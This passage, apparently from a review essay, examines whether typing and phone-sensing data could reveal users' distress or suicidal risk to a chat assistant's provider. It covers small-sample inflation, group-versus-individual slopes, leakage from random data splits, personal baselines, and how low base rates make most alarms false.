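| AUC | 0.85 (0.83–0.88) | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.90 (0.82–0.97) |

Parkinson's disease makes movement slow and stiff, so an effect on typing is expected. The good results for Parkinson's are no evidence that sadness or fear would show up as clearly. The pooled sensitivity for the psychiatric models is based on only three of the four, because only accuracy was reported for the fourth, and its interval runs from 65% to 100%. The ten psychiatric studies in the wider review include one on a sleep disorder and one on the clumsiness of people who have just woken up.

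Alfalahi and colleagues also compared types of study across all the conditions. Models did worse when the labels came from patients' own reports (AUC 0.78, specificity 76%) than when clinicians had confirmed them (AUC 0.86, specificity 87%). They also did worse on typing from daily life (AUC 0.82) than on typing from a clinic (AUC 0.89). A chat assistant would face the harder case in both comparisons, because it would deal with everyday typing and would rarely have a clinician's assessment to learn from.

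Almost all the pooled studies compared known patients with healthy volunteers, which leaves out most of the difficult cases. An assistant's users include people who are tired, mildly anxious, recovering from depression or in pain, and a model has to classify them too.

### Larger samples, smaller effects

Braund and colleagues' 2023 study of 934 Australian pupils, aged 14 on average, is one of the few to use a measure explicitly labelled as distress. The pupils completed the Distress Questionnaire-5, which has five questions about general psychological distress, along with questionnaires on depression, anxiety and insomnia. Within two weeks, they did two typing tasks on their phones, copying a text for 30 seconds and writing 200 to 250 characters on a given topic. The second task is closer to writing a message to an assistant.

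Pupils with more symptoms of depression typed slightly faster, although the researchers had expected them to type more slowly. Only one association in the whole sample remained significant after correction for the large number of comparisons. More distressed pupils took slightly less time from pressing one key to releasing the next. The correlation was about 0.07 in size, so distress accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in that measure. Girls and boys tended to show opposite patterns, but neither pattern was significant after correction.

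Weak signals can sometimes add up, so Braund and colleagues also combined the typing features. They trained several kinds of machine learning model on data from 80% of the pupils and tested them on the other 20%. The models could not predict symptoms from typing features alone.

In defence of the smaller studies, these pupils averaged only 338 key presses each, whereas the participants in Mastoras and colleagues' study averaged more than nine hours of typing. A longer record might reveal differences that a few minutes of typing can't. But many users would type to an assistant for only a few minutes before it had to decide whether something was wrong.

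Mindstrong, the company where Thomas Insel worked, collected long records from a large group. As early evidence, its co-founder Paul Dagum reported in 2018 that seven days of phone use could predict how 27 volunteers, aged 18 to 34, scored on tests of memory, language and other mental abilities. That was a claim about cognition, and the volunteers were too few to support a medical product. Mindstrong nevertheless built an app to follow patients through their typing and scrolling, and later offered remote therapy and psychiatric care to people with serious mental illness. It closed in early 2023, and another mental health company, SonderMind, took over its technology.

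Companies fail for many reasons, so the closure is weak evidence about the method. Data from the app are better evidence. A 2025 paper by Braund and colleagues describes an analysis of Mindstrong data by Yang and colleagues, who found that people typed more slowly at times when they were more depressed. They found no association between depression and speed when they compared one person with another.

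*Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma* (Short, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that used the same app with 1,072 people who had gone to emergency departments in the United States, most after a car crash and the others after an assault, a fall or another trauma. The app recorded their typing in every program on their Android phones, and over eight weeks they answered short surveys about ten kinds of symptom, including depression, anxiety, pain and poor sleep. The researchers began with 943 measurements of typing and scrolling. They used half of the data to find associations and the other half to confirm them, which was stricter than what most of the smaller studies did.

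People in more pain typed more slowly, with correlations of up to about 0.25. Typing was correlated with reliving the trauma, and slow scrolling with mental fatigue, at 0.18 to 0.19. Changes within the same person were much more weakly correlated with pain, poor sleep, mental fatigue, bodily symptoms, reliving the trauma and being constantly on edge, mostly at 0.06 to 0.10. Short and colleagues list no confirmed association for depression or anxiety. Pain had the strongest correlation, but someone with a sore wrist after a crash would type slowly whatever their state of mind.

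The same measurements were nearly useless for predicting who would get worse over the following months. For feeling on edge, they flagged 50% to 54% of the people who got worse and 48% to 53% of those who did not, which is about as accurate as chance. For pain, 77% of all participants did not get worse, compared with 75% to 79% of those who were not flagged. Short and colleagues see some promise for screening in the second figure, but a test that flagged nobody would have done just as well.

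### Where the findings agree

Ren and colleagues, in their 2026 review of online behaviour and depression, found that results for typing speed depended on the measure and the symptom. In one study, people who had lost interest in things left longer intervals between keys, while irritable people left shorter ones, though these results came without a correction for multiple comparisons. The main studies compare as follows:

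| Measure | Findings for depression, distress or bipolar disorder |
|---|---|
| Typing speed | Slower in Zulueta and colleagues; slightly faster in Vesel and colleagues and in Braund and colleagues (2023) |
| Hold time | Longer in Mastoras and colleagues; no difference after correction in Braund and colleagues (2023) |
| Irregularity | Greater in Vesel and colleagues, Ajilore and colleagues and Mastoras and colleagues |
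| Autocorrections | More in Zulueta and colleagues and Vesel and colleagues |
| Backspaces | No link to depression in Zulueta and colleagues; no difference in the raw rate in Liu and colleagues |
| Session length | Shorter in Vesel and colleagues; shorter but not significantly in Zulueta and colleagues |

Irregular typing is the best-supported finding. Three studies had results in the same direction, including one that did not use BiAffect, but they measured irregularity differently. Vesel and colleagues measured the spread of intervals between keystrokes within a session, Ajilore and colleagues measured how unpredictable the order of the intervals was, and Mastoras and colleagues measured the variation in how fast the fingers moved between keys.

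The two studies' matching results on autocorrection would be hard to apply to other keyboards. Both studies used BiAffect, and Vesel and colleagues note that its autocorrect is simpler than Apple's, which adapts to the user.

The direction of the difference in typing speed is unsettled, and the effects are small. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.07 between typing and group membership would give an AUC of about 0.54, and a correlation of 0.25 would give about 0.64. The models with AUCs near 0.9 combine several features and use much more typing from each person, so their better performance could be real. Still, an AUC of 0.98 in 24 people is hard to reconcile with almost no effect in 934, and the small studies most likely overstate the effect. Small samples are common in this field, but the two studies with the highest AUCs here had only about half the median sample size in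 Dumas and colleagues' review.

Other data from phones may be more informative about mood than typing is. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 15 studies of smartphone use. In one, outgoing calls, the number of people contacted and screen time all changed in the week or two before a depressive episode. Fewer measures distinguished the period before mania, and another analysis found effects that varied with the measure and the time window. An assistant's provider wouldn't ordinarily see someone's calls, so even the review's more promising results would be of little help to it.

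Very few of these studies measured how people felt at about the time they were typing. The PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 cover the previous two weeks, and the pupils in Braund and colleagues' study could do the typing tasks days after the questionnaires. Ajilore and colleagues asked about mood every day but related irregular typing to each person's ratings over the whole period, not day by day. Short and colleagues came closest by pairing each survey with typing from the same day and the day before. They found only weak associations between typing and changes in symptoms.

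People in acute distress are even rarer in the data, though they can be studied. Liu and colleagues cite work in which people with suicidal thoughts and unstable moods used the BiAffect keyboard for 54 days on average. In their own study, they excluded anyone with active suicidal ideation and referred them for urgent psychiatric assessment. That was responsible, but it means their results can't show how people type in a crisis.

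## Why group findings weaken when applied to one person

Irregular typing is the best supported of these group findings, but an assistant would have to judge one person on one evening. People with depression may type more irregularly than other people, even if their typing is no more irregular when they are depressed than when they are well. The difference between the groups could come from something that doesn't change with mood, such as age, medication or a slow phone.

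### Two slopes that can have opposite signs

A simple statistical model separates the two possibilities. Let xᵢₜ be the irregularity of person i's typing on evening t, and mᵢ that person's average over all evenings. The model gives one slope to the average and another to the evening's deviation from it:

distressᵢₜ = a + B × mᵢ + W × (xᵢₜ − mᵢ) + uᵢ + eᵢₜ

B is the between-person slope, the difference in average distress between two people whose average irregularity differs by one unit. W is the within-person slope, the change in one person's distress when their irregularity rises one unit above their own average. The constant a sets the overall level, uᵢ covers lasting differences between people that their typing does not explain, and eᵢₜ covers everything else about that evening. Comparing patients with healthy people estimates B, but a provider trying to detect when a person is having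 a bad evening needs W.

In this invented example, irregularity is the standard deviation of the intervals between keys, and users rate their distress from 0 to 10.

| | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Evening 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 ms, distress 3 | 120 ms, distress 2 | 140 ms, distress 1 | 120 ms, distress 2 |
| Ben | 200 ms, distress 5 | 220 ms, distress 4 | 240 ms, distress 3 | 220 ms, distress 4 |
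| Chloe | 300 ms, distress 7 | 320 ms, distress 6 | 340 ms, distress 5 | 320 ms, distress 6 |

Across the three users' averages, an extra 100 ms goes with 2 more points of distress, so B = +0.02 points per ms. Within each user, an extra 20 ms goes with 1 point less, so W = −0.05. Perhaps all three type short, flat replies at a steady pace when they feel worst. A researcher who pooled the nine evenings, ignoring who was typing, would get a slope of about +0.017, which is close to B and opposite in sign to W. A provider that flagged everyone above 250 ms would flag Chloe every evening and Ana never. If it flagged rises in each user's irregularity instead, it would pick out the evening when that user was least distressed.

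Typing is a more familiar example of the same reversal. Fast typists make fewer typos than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more typos when typing faster. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) takes this example from earlier work by Hamaker.

In studies that estimated both within-person and between-person slopes from real data, one slope was a poor guide to the other. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* relates phone use to depressed mood on a scale of 0 to 4. For night-time use, the within-person slope was −0.02 and the between-person slope was 0.08. For the number of apps, they were −0.03 and 0.08. The signs differ, but none of the four estimates was distinguishable from zero. In the Mindstrong data, typing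 speed was linked to depression only within people, whereas Short and colleagues' typing study found weaker links within people than between them.

### How much individuals differ from the group

Fisher and colleagues reused data from six studies that had measured each person dozens of times or more. In the first study, 78 people, 43 of them with an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their symptoms four times a day for 30 days. The researchers calculated correlations between symptoms both across all 78 people at a single survey and across a single person's surveys.

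| Symptoms | Average correlation between people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation of the within-person correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of interest | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Depressed mood and loss of interest are the two main symptoms of depression. Between people, one accounted for about 56% of the variation in the other, compared with about 22% within the average person.

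The average person's result also poorly predicts other people's. If the within-person correlations between fear and avoidance followed a bell curve, about one person in six would have a correlation below zero. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that a small portion of these participants did have negative correlations, and so seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. With about 130 surveys per person, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of less than 0.1, so most of the variation between people looks real.

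Group results did carry over to individuals in some of the other comparisons. In three samples, the average correlation between positive and negative feelings differed by no more than 0.08 between the group and individual analyses. Fisher and colleagues count four such agreements and five disagreements. Their most quoted result, that variation was up to four times larger in individuals than in groups, is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their group figure measures how much a correlation changed from one survey to the next among much the same people, and averaging over dozens of people keeps that change small.

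These were mostly links between one self-report and another. Links between mood and a physical measurement may vary just as much from person to person. According to *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, people with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but a study that followed 30 individuals found that the relationship between cortisol and mood differed greatly between them. The same could easily be true of typing, with W positive for one user and negative for another.

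### When a model recognises the person

Lasting differences between people can also make a model look far more accurate than it is. If researchers divide typing sessions between training and test data at random, most participants will have sessions in both, and the model can score well by recognising a participant and repeating that person's label from the training data.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the problem with four imaginary walkers. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model trained on nine of each person's ten recordings can label the remaining ones as healthy or having Parkinson's with 100% accuracy by memorising the four speeds, because no two people walk at the same speed. For a walker who was not in the training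 data, it is right about half the time.

Saeb and colleagues used real phone data to test whether a model's error depends on how its data is divided. The model recognised activities such as walking and sitting. When they divided the recordings at random between training and testing, the error was about 2% however many people took part. When they kept each person's recordings together in one set, it was 27% with two people and about 7% with thirty. They also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and 28 of them had divided the data at random. Where they could extract the error, the median was 5.6% in those papers and 13% in papers that kept each person's data together.

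In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues measured how well a model recognizes individual participants, separately from how well it detects disease. They shuffled the diagnoses among participants, giving all of a person's recordings the same random label. A model can't learn anything about disease from such labels, so a sound test should give an AUC of 0.5. With voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, dividing the recordings at random between training and test sets gave about 0.95, no worse than with the real diagnoses. Data from a phone-tapping task, which is closer to typing, showed a weaker effect, and the model also detected some sign of the disease. The effect shrank as the number of participants grew, since 290 people are harder to tell apart than 22.

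Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, report that AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.780 for diagnosing Parkinson's disease from voice. They also predicted its severity from 5,875 recordings of 42 patients. When they divided the recordings randomly between training and test sets, the model explained 10.5% of the variation in severity. It did slightly worse than giving everyone the average score when they kept each patient's recordings in the same set and changed nothing else.

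The same doubt applies to one of the largest typing studies, *Smartphone accelerometer data as a proxy for clinical data* (Bennett, Ross and colleagues, 2022). It used data from 291 BiAffect keyboard users to predict whether a person's depression score was about to change by four points or more. Typing alone gave an AUC of 0.94. Each person contributed almost ten weeks of data on average, and Bennett and colleagues don't report keeping a participant's weeks together when they split the data for training and testing. When they added clinical information, the most informative predictors were the previous depression score, age and phone size. Age and phone size can't explain why a score changed this week and not last week. They may indicate whose scores tend to fluctuate, but they would also help a model recognise a participant.

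Carlier and colleagues note that individual typing features correlate only weakly with emotion, even though deep learning models reportedly achieve high accuracy. The models could reach that accuracy by combining many weak signals or by recognising who is typing.

Some researchers defend splitting the data at random. According to Chaibub Neto and colleagues, these researchers argue that in a small, varied sample the training data may include no one like the person left out, so splitting by person makes the model look worse than necessary. Little, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, also argues that splitting by person leaves an important problem unsolved. Chaibub Neto and colleagues answer that the way to fix too little variety is to add participants. That seems right for an assistant, because the model would not have been trained on data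 from its new users.

Choosing the best of several models adds an error that splitting the data by person does not remove. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated studies of 40 people with no real effect in the data. Choosing the best of eight models and then testing only that one for significance gave a false positive in 24% of the simulations, when the rate should have been about 5%. Repeating the whole selection inside the test reduced this to 4%.

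### Tests on new people and new years

Most tests on people or years outside the training data use general phone sensing, such as location and sleep, rather than typing. Braund and colleagues did test typing models on pupils outside the training data, and found no useful prediction.

The broadest phone-sensing test is GLOBEM, a University of Washington benchmark. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) followed 497 students for ten weeks in one or more of the years from 2018 to 2021. An app recorded location, calls, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a wristband recorded steps and sleep. The researchers then tested how well 18 algorithms could identify students who had reported at least mild symptoms. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5.

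| Test data | Best score by any algorithm | Score of the algorithm that did best on the same people's later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The same people's later weeks | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| A year left out of training | 0.547 | 0.502 |
| The other side of the pandemic | 0.528 | 0.519 |
| The same people in a different year | 0.573 | 0.494 |

The best algorithm therefore did no better than guessing on data from a new year. Part of the drop may reflect the pandemic, which halved the students' daily steps. But all four years of data came from the same university and the same season, and an assistant's users vary far more than these students did. As the last row shows, even a student's own data from an earlier year helped very little.

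Xu and colleagues also showed how distinctive such data are. They treated each student's record for one year as a separate person, 705 in all, and trained a simple model on 50 days of data from each to identify the person from a single day's data. It was right 46% of the time, compared with 0.14% for guessing.

More recent results are mixed. *Predicting and Monitoring Symptoms in Diagnosed Depression Using Mobile Phone Data* (Ikäheimonen, Luong and colleagues, 2024) reports a model tested on a held-out quarter of participants, roughly 20 to 25 people. The model separated PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more from lower ones with 82% accuracy, and detected whether a participant crossed that cut-off or stayed on one side of it with 75% accuracy. These results are much better than GLOBEM's, but the sample mixed patients in treatment for depression with healthy volunteers, so it probably had more people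 far from the cut-off than a group of students would. The accuracy figures also depend on how many participants were depressed and how often participants crossed the cut-off.

Alve applied the stricter test to two public datasets. Wrist movement distinguished 23 patients with depression from 32 other people with an AUC of 0.928, and the result remained significant without the hospital patients. The test can therefore detect a strong signal. Phone sensing in 38 students, 7 of whom were depressed, gave an AUC of 0.636, with an interval from 0.388 to 0.858, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model identified one of the seven depressed students. With so few depressed students, this result can't rule out a moderate effect.

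### Comparing people with themselves

The obvious remedy is a personal baseline. A provider would record a user's typing for some weeks, calculate the usual value of each feature and its usual spread, and then score each new day:

score = (today's value − usual value) ÷ usual spread

If a user's typing irregularity averages 220 ms with a standard deviation of 20 ms, an evening at 280 ms is three standard deviations above average. The provider might calculate separate baselines for phone and laptop, or for mornings and nights, but each would need its own data. Xu and colleagues used the median and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which a few unusual days distort less than they distort the mean and standard deviation.

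A score of 3 shows only that the user's typing was unusual that evening. A sprained wrist, a new keyboard or good news could all produce it. To learn how distress affects a particular user's typing, the provider would also need that user's own ratings of how they felt on good days and bad ones. Someone with one bad evening a month would supply only about a dozen examples of distress a year.

Even volunteers rarely provide enough labels. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) required at least 30 days with both mood ratings and location data. Only 15 of 48 people in one public dataset and 31 of 116 in another met that standard. People also answer less often as a study goes on. *Take it Personally* (2026), which tests personal models of emotion based on pulse data, had to choose its split between earlier and later days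 to compensate for this decline.

The reported gains in accuracy from personal models can be large. *Mood Prediction of Patients With Mood Disorders by Machine Learning* describes a study by LiKamWa and colleagues that tracked 32 people's calls, messages, app use and location for two months. A general model predicted mood with 66% accuracy, and personal models reached 93%.

DeMasi and colleagues explain how such a gain can arise without any useful information from the phone. Most people report much the same mood most of the time. A personal model can learn that usual mood and be right on most days, and it will beat a general model that has to treat everyone alike. It should instead have to beat the guess that each person is always in their usual state. DeMasi and colleagues tested models based on location data against that guess:

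| Daily prediction | Error when guessing the person's usual state | Error of the personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, first dataset | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Happiness, second dataset | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Stress, second dataset | 25.2% | 23.4% |

None of the models did significantly better than the guess, and one did worse. About 77% of the similar studies they reviewed had not made this comparison. *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* did, but its personal models also failed to improve on simple averages of past mood, according to DeMasi and colleagues. In *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, Allgaier and Pryss (2024) found a similar pattern in seven sets of health questionnaires, where a user's last answer sometimes predicted the next one better than a complex model did.

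DeMasi and colleagues studied small groups from the general population, and they acknowledge that people with mood disorders may vary more. Guessing each person's usual state would then be less accurate, and a model would have more variation to predict. Their results also come from location data, so a personal model based on typing might do better. But a model that only predicts someone's usual state will miss an unusually bad evening, which is what an assistant would be trying to detect.

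A baseline can't help with new users. Someone who opens an account in the middle of a crisis has no usual pattern on record, so the provider would have to fall back on a general model. People who were already unwell when recording began are even harder to assess, because their baseline describes them in distress. Continued distress would register as almost no change, and recovery could be flagged as distress. Lampe, Collins and colleagues (2026) had a form of this problem in *Interindividual differences in digital phenotypes of major depressive disorder*. They sorted 297 people with depression into two or three groups by their sleep, heart rate and social contact over 90 days, but could not tell how those patterns differed from the same people's behaviour when well.

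Baselines also go out of date. *Smartphone keyboard dynamics predict affect in suicidal ideation* reports that its models fitted significantly better when they allowed each participant to shift from week to week in their own way. A provider could keep updating the baseline to follow such shifts, but if depression came on slowly over two months, its effects on typing would become part of the baseline and look normal.

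### Who is likely to be misread

GLOBEM measured a difference in error between one year's students and another's. For many other kinds of user, studies have measured only differences in typing. These are weaker evidence that error would differ, since a well-designed model could allow for them. The last column of this table is inference.

| Users | What typing studies have measured | Plausible error |
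|---|---|---|
| Older people | Far slower and more variable typing at 70 than at 20 (Vesel and colleagues) | Mistaking ordinary typing for distress |
| People with motor impairments | Typing distinguishes Parkinson's disease with a pooled AUC of 0.85 (Alfalahi and colleagues) | Mistaking stiffness or tremor for distress |
| Shift workers | Slower and more variable typing at midnight than at midday (Vesel and colleagues) | Mistaking a night shift for insomnia |
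| Second-language writers | A tentative link between short pauses and finding words (Dinc and colleagues) | Mistaking a search for vocabulary for hesitation |
| People on medication | Too few participants to separate the effects of drugs and disorder (Ajilore and colleagues) | Mistaking a side effect for a symptom |

Age is the clearest example. In Vesel and colleagues' data, variability differed far more between young and old users than between severely depressed users and those without symptoms. A model trained on students could therefore rate a healthy 70-year-old as far more abnormal than a severely depressed 20-year-old. Many of the samples were young, including the 14-year-old pupils and Mastoras and colleagues' participants, who were all under 40. Bennett and colleagues' sample was older, averaging 41, but their app ran only on iPhones, which they warn may have excluded people on lower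 incomes.

Ross and colleagues found that typing can help estimate how quickly people with mood disorders process information and how well they plan, without demographic or clinical information. A model meant to detect distress could therefore respond instead to slower thinking caused by tiredness, illness or age.

A general model can also miss distress. If it learned to ignore slow typing because many older users type slowly, it would overlook a young user who had slowed down.

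Comparing each person's typing with their own baseline would remove differences that stay constant, such as those caused by a permanent tremor or a settled habit of working nights, but not those that change. A bilingual user may write to an assistant in English at work and in Polish at home, and a nurse on rotating shifts may start a sedating drug the same week she moves to nights. Both could type very differently from their baselines without feeling any worse.

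## Why most alarms would be false when distress is rare

Even a model that allowed for all these differences could be wrong about most of the people it flagged. Sensitivity is measured only among users in distress and specificity only among the rest, but alarms come from both groups, and users who are not in distress usually far outnumber those who are.

### Calculating the positive predictive value

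Let s be the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the base rate, the share of users who have the condition when the test runs. Correct flags then make up a share s × b of all users, and false alarms make up (1 − c) × (1 − b). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct:

PPV = s × b ÷ [s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)]

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The table applies an imaginary test with 80% sensitivity at this base rate, and also to a milder state that affects one user in ten. Typing models have not come near this test's accuracy on large groups of new people.

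| | Base rate 0.15%, specificity 90% | Base rate 0.15%, specificity 99% | Base rate 10%, specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the condition | 1,500 | 1,500 | 100,000 |
| Correct flags | 1,200 | 1,200 | 80,000 |
| False alarms | 99,850 | 9,985 | 90,000 |
| PPV | 1.2% | 11% | 47% |

With 90% specificity, the test makes about 83 false alarms for every correct flag. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since finding all 1,500 people would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 1.5%. Raising specificity helps much more, but it would have to reach about 99.88% for half the flags to be correct.

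The same calculation is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone has the condition by the likelihood ratio, s ÷ (1 − c), which is 8 for the test with 90% specificity and 80 for the test with 99%. In *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate that at a base rate of 1%, a PPV of 10% needs a likelihood ratio of 11, and a PPV of 50% needs 99. They consider ratios of that size unrealistic in most medical research.

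OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its own content-based detection, where it calls PPV "precision" and sensitivity "recall". It accepts some false positives to get useful recall, and notes that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, so the test with 90% specificity would raise about 90 million false alarms a week.

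### How common distress might be

OpenAI warns that its estimates, including the 0.15%, may change substantially. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would account for two-thirds of that figure, unless OpenAI corrected for them. The company also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one of these groups.

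The more serious limitation for typing data is that the 0.15% counts people who put their suicidal planning or intent into words, and who could be identified from those words alone. A typing model would be most useful for people who had disclosed nothing, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

Population surveys give a rough idea of how common distress is. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance abuse, published results from more than 60,000 people surveyed in 2025. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) covers the United States from August 2021 to August 2023, and *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm* (Butt, Randall and colleagues) covers England in 2023/4.

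| Condition | Group | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (Brody and Hughes) | US, 12 and over | Past two weeks | 13.1% |
| Moderate or severe anxiety symptoms (SAMHSA) | US, 18 and over | Past two weeks | 6.6% |
| Moderate or severe anxiety symptoms (SAMHSA) | US, 12 to 17 | Past two weeks | 18.0% |
| Suicidal thoughts (Butt and colleagues) | England, 16 to 74 | Past year | 6.7% |
| Serious thoughts of suicide (SAMHSA) | US, 18 and over | Past year | 5.3% |
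| Serious thoughts of suicide (SAMHSA) | US, 12 to 17 | Past year | 10.3% |
| Suicide plan (SAMHSA) | US, 18 and over | Past year | 1.8% |

A base rate of 10% is therefore plausible for depression or anxiety over two weeks, though fewer people would feel bad on any one evening. The answers also depend on how researchers ask. The English figure comes from face-to-face interviews, and people generally reported more when they typed their answers into a laptop.

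Yearly figures can't give a weekly base rate. If each American adult who made a suicide plan did so in only one week of the year, about 0.035% would be planning in an average week. If they were all planning every week, the share would be 1.8%. OpenAI's 0.15% lies within that range, so comparing it with the yearly figure doesn't show how many users keep their plans to themselves.

Survey results also differ on how often people keep suicidal thoughts to themselves. In the Dutch survey described in *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, 48% of the 719 people who had such thoughts in the past year had not disclosed them. Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, found that 75.6% of 1,074 people who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone. The Americans may have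 had many more years to tell someone, which could explain part of the difference. People may also be more or less open with a chat assistant than with a friend or a doctor.

If one user kept silent for each one who disclosed, the base rate of undisclosed planning would again be 0.15%, and about 1.2% of the alarms from the test with 90% specificity would again be correct. If nine kept silent for each one who disclosed, about 10% of the alarms would be correct. But the test might also miss more of the users who kept silent, because any effect on their typing might be weaker. In the Dutch survey, people who had not disclosed their suicidal thoughts were less likely to have them often or to be severely distressed.

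People who use assistants may also differ from the general public. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found more depressive symptoms among those who used AI more often. The same group's *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026) found no association between AI use and later symptoms, so it doesn't support the idea that AI use makes people depressed. But if people with more symptoms use assistants more, for whatever reason, distress will be more common among users than in population surveys.

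### Testing the same people every week

All these figures are for a single week. A provider that tested its users every week would have 52 chances a year to misjudge each of them. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of users who were not in distress each week, and the errors were independent, the share of those users flagged at least once in a year would be:

1 − 0.99⁵² = 41%

If a weekly check had a 10% false-alarm rate and its errors were independent from week to week, a person who was never distressed would have a 99.6% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. To keep that chance at 1%, the weekly rate would have to be about 0.02%.

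In practice the errors would not be independent, because many of their causes, such as a tremor, a night job or an old phone, persist from week to week. Suppose a tenth of users had an 8% chance of a false alarm each week and the rest had a 0.22% chance, which still averages 1%. About 20% of users would then get at least one false alarm in a year, rather than the 41% expected if everyone had an independent 1% chance each week. The total number of false alarms would not change, but four-fifths of them would fall on the higher-risk tenth, at about four per person per year.

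Lasting errors also weaken the remedy of acting only after flags in two successive weeks. With 80% sensitivity, 99% specificity and independent errors, this would leave about 960 correct flags and 100 false alarms per million users, a PPV of 91%. If the test wrongly flagged the same people both times, all 9,985 false alarms would remain and the PPV would be about 9%. Waiting a week would also be far too slow for someone planning suicide, and a short period of distress might be over by then.

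### What suicide-prediction models have achieved

Psychiatrists have faced this problem for decades when predicting suicide. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false alarms, and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. The paper reports that every later prospective study had similar results, and argues that services should try to give all patients adequate care instead of relying on risk assessment.

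Even with machine learning and larger datasets, most alarms are still false. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 models, most of which had a PPV below 1% for deaths by suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies. The AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, but the PPV was only 6% for suicide and 16% to 17% for self-harm treated in hospital. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models also missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

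The best results came from studies that compared people who had harmed themselves with chosen controls. For self-harm, these studies had a pooled AUC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%, compared with 0.80 and 46% in studies that followed whole groups. Studies with chosen controls often include equal numbers of cases and controls, which makes the base rate 50%. At that rate, 89% of alarms from the hypothetical test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be correct, compared with 1.2% among OpenAI's users. Most typing studies have the same problem, because their proportion of distressed people differs from that among an assistant's users.

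Spittal and colleagues also calculated how PPV would vary between populations. These are their results for a likelihood ratio of 8, the same as that imaginary test's, and for a much better model:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV with a likelihood ratio of 8 | PPV with a likelihood ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 3.9% | 20% |
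| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 14% | 51% |
| More self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 60% | 91% |

They conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Reaching a ratio of 50 would usually require such high specificity that the model would miss most cases. Predicting an event months ahead from medical records may well be harder than detecting how someone feels now, so typing models could do better than these. But an assistant's users are closer to the general population than to patients who have just left hospital.

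Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They identified five models that performed well on outside data, and they see these as an answer to general scepticism about prediction. But only 14 of the 167 models they reviewed had been tested on outside data, and they rated every study that developed a model as having a high risk of bias. The two reviews disagree partly because Seyedsalehi and colleagues judged performance mainly by AUC and by how well predicted risks matched actual ones, whereas Spittal and colleagues gave more weight to PPV and sensitivity.

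### When a low predictive value is acceptable

A low PPV may not matter much if the response to a flag is mild. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue that a low PPV may be acceptable when being flagged does no harm and the help has other benefits. Fazel helped develop one of the tools they defend, but the argument doesn't depend on that tool. They concede that frequent false alarms could lead staff to start ignoring them.

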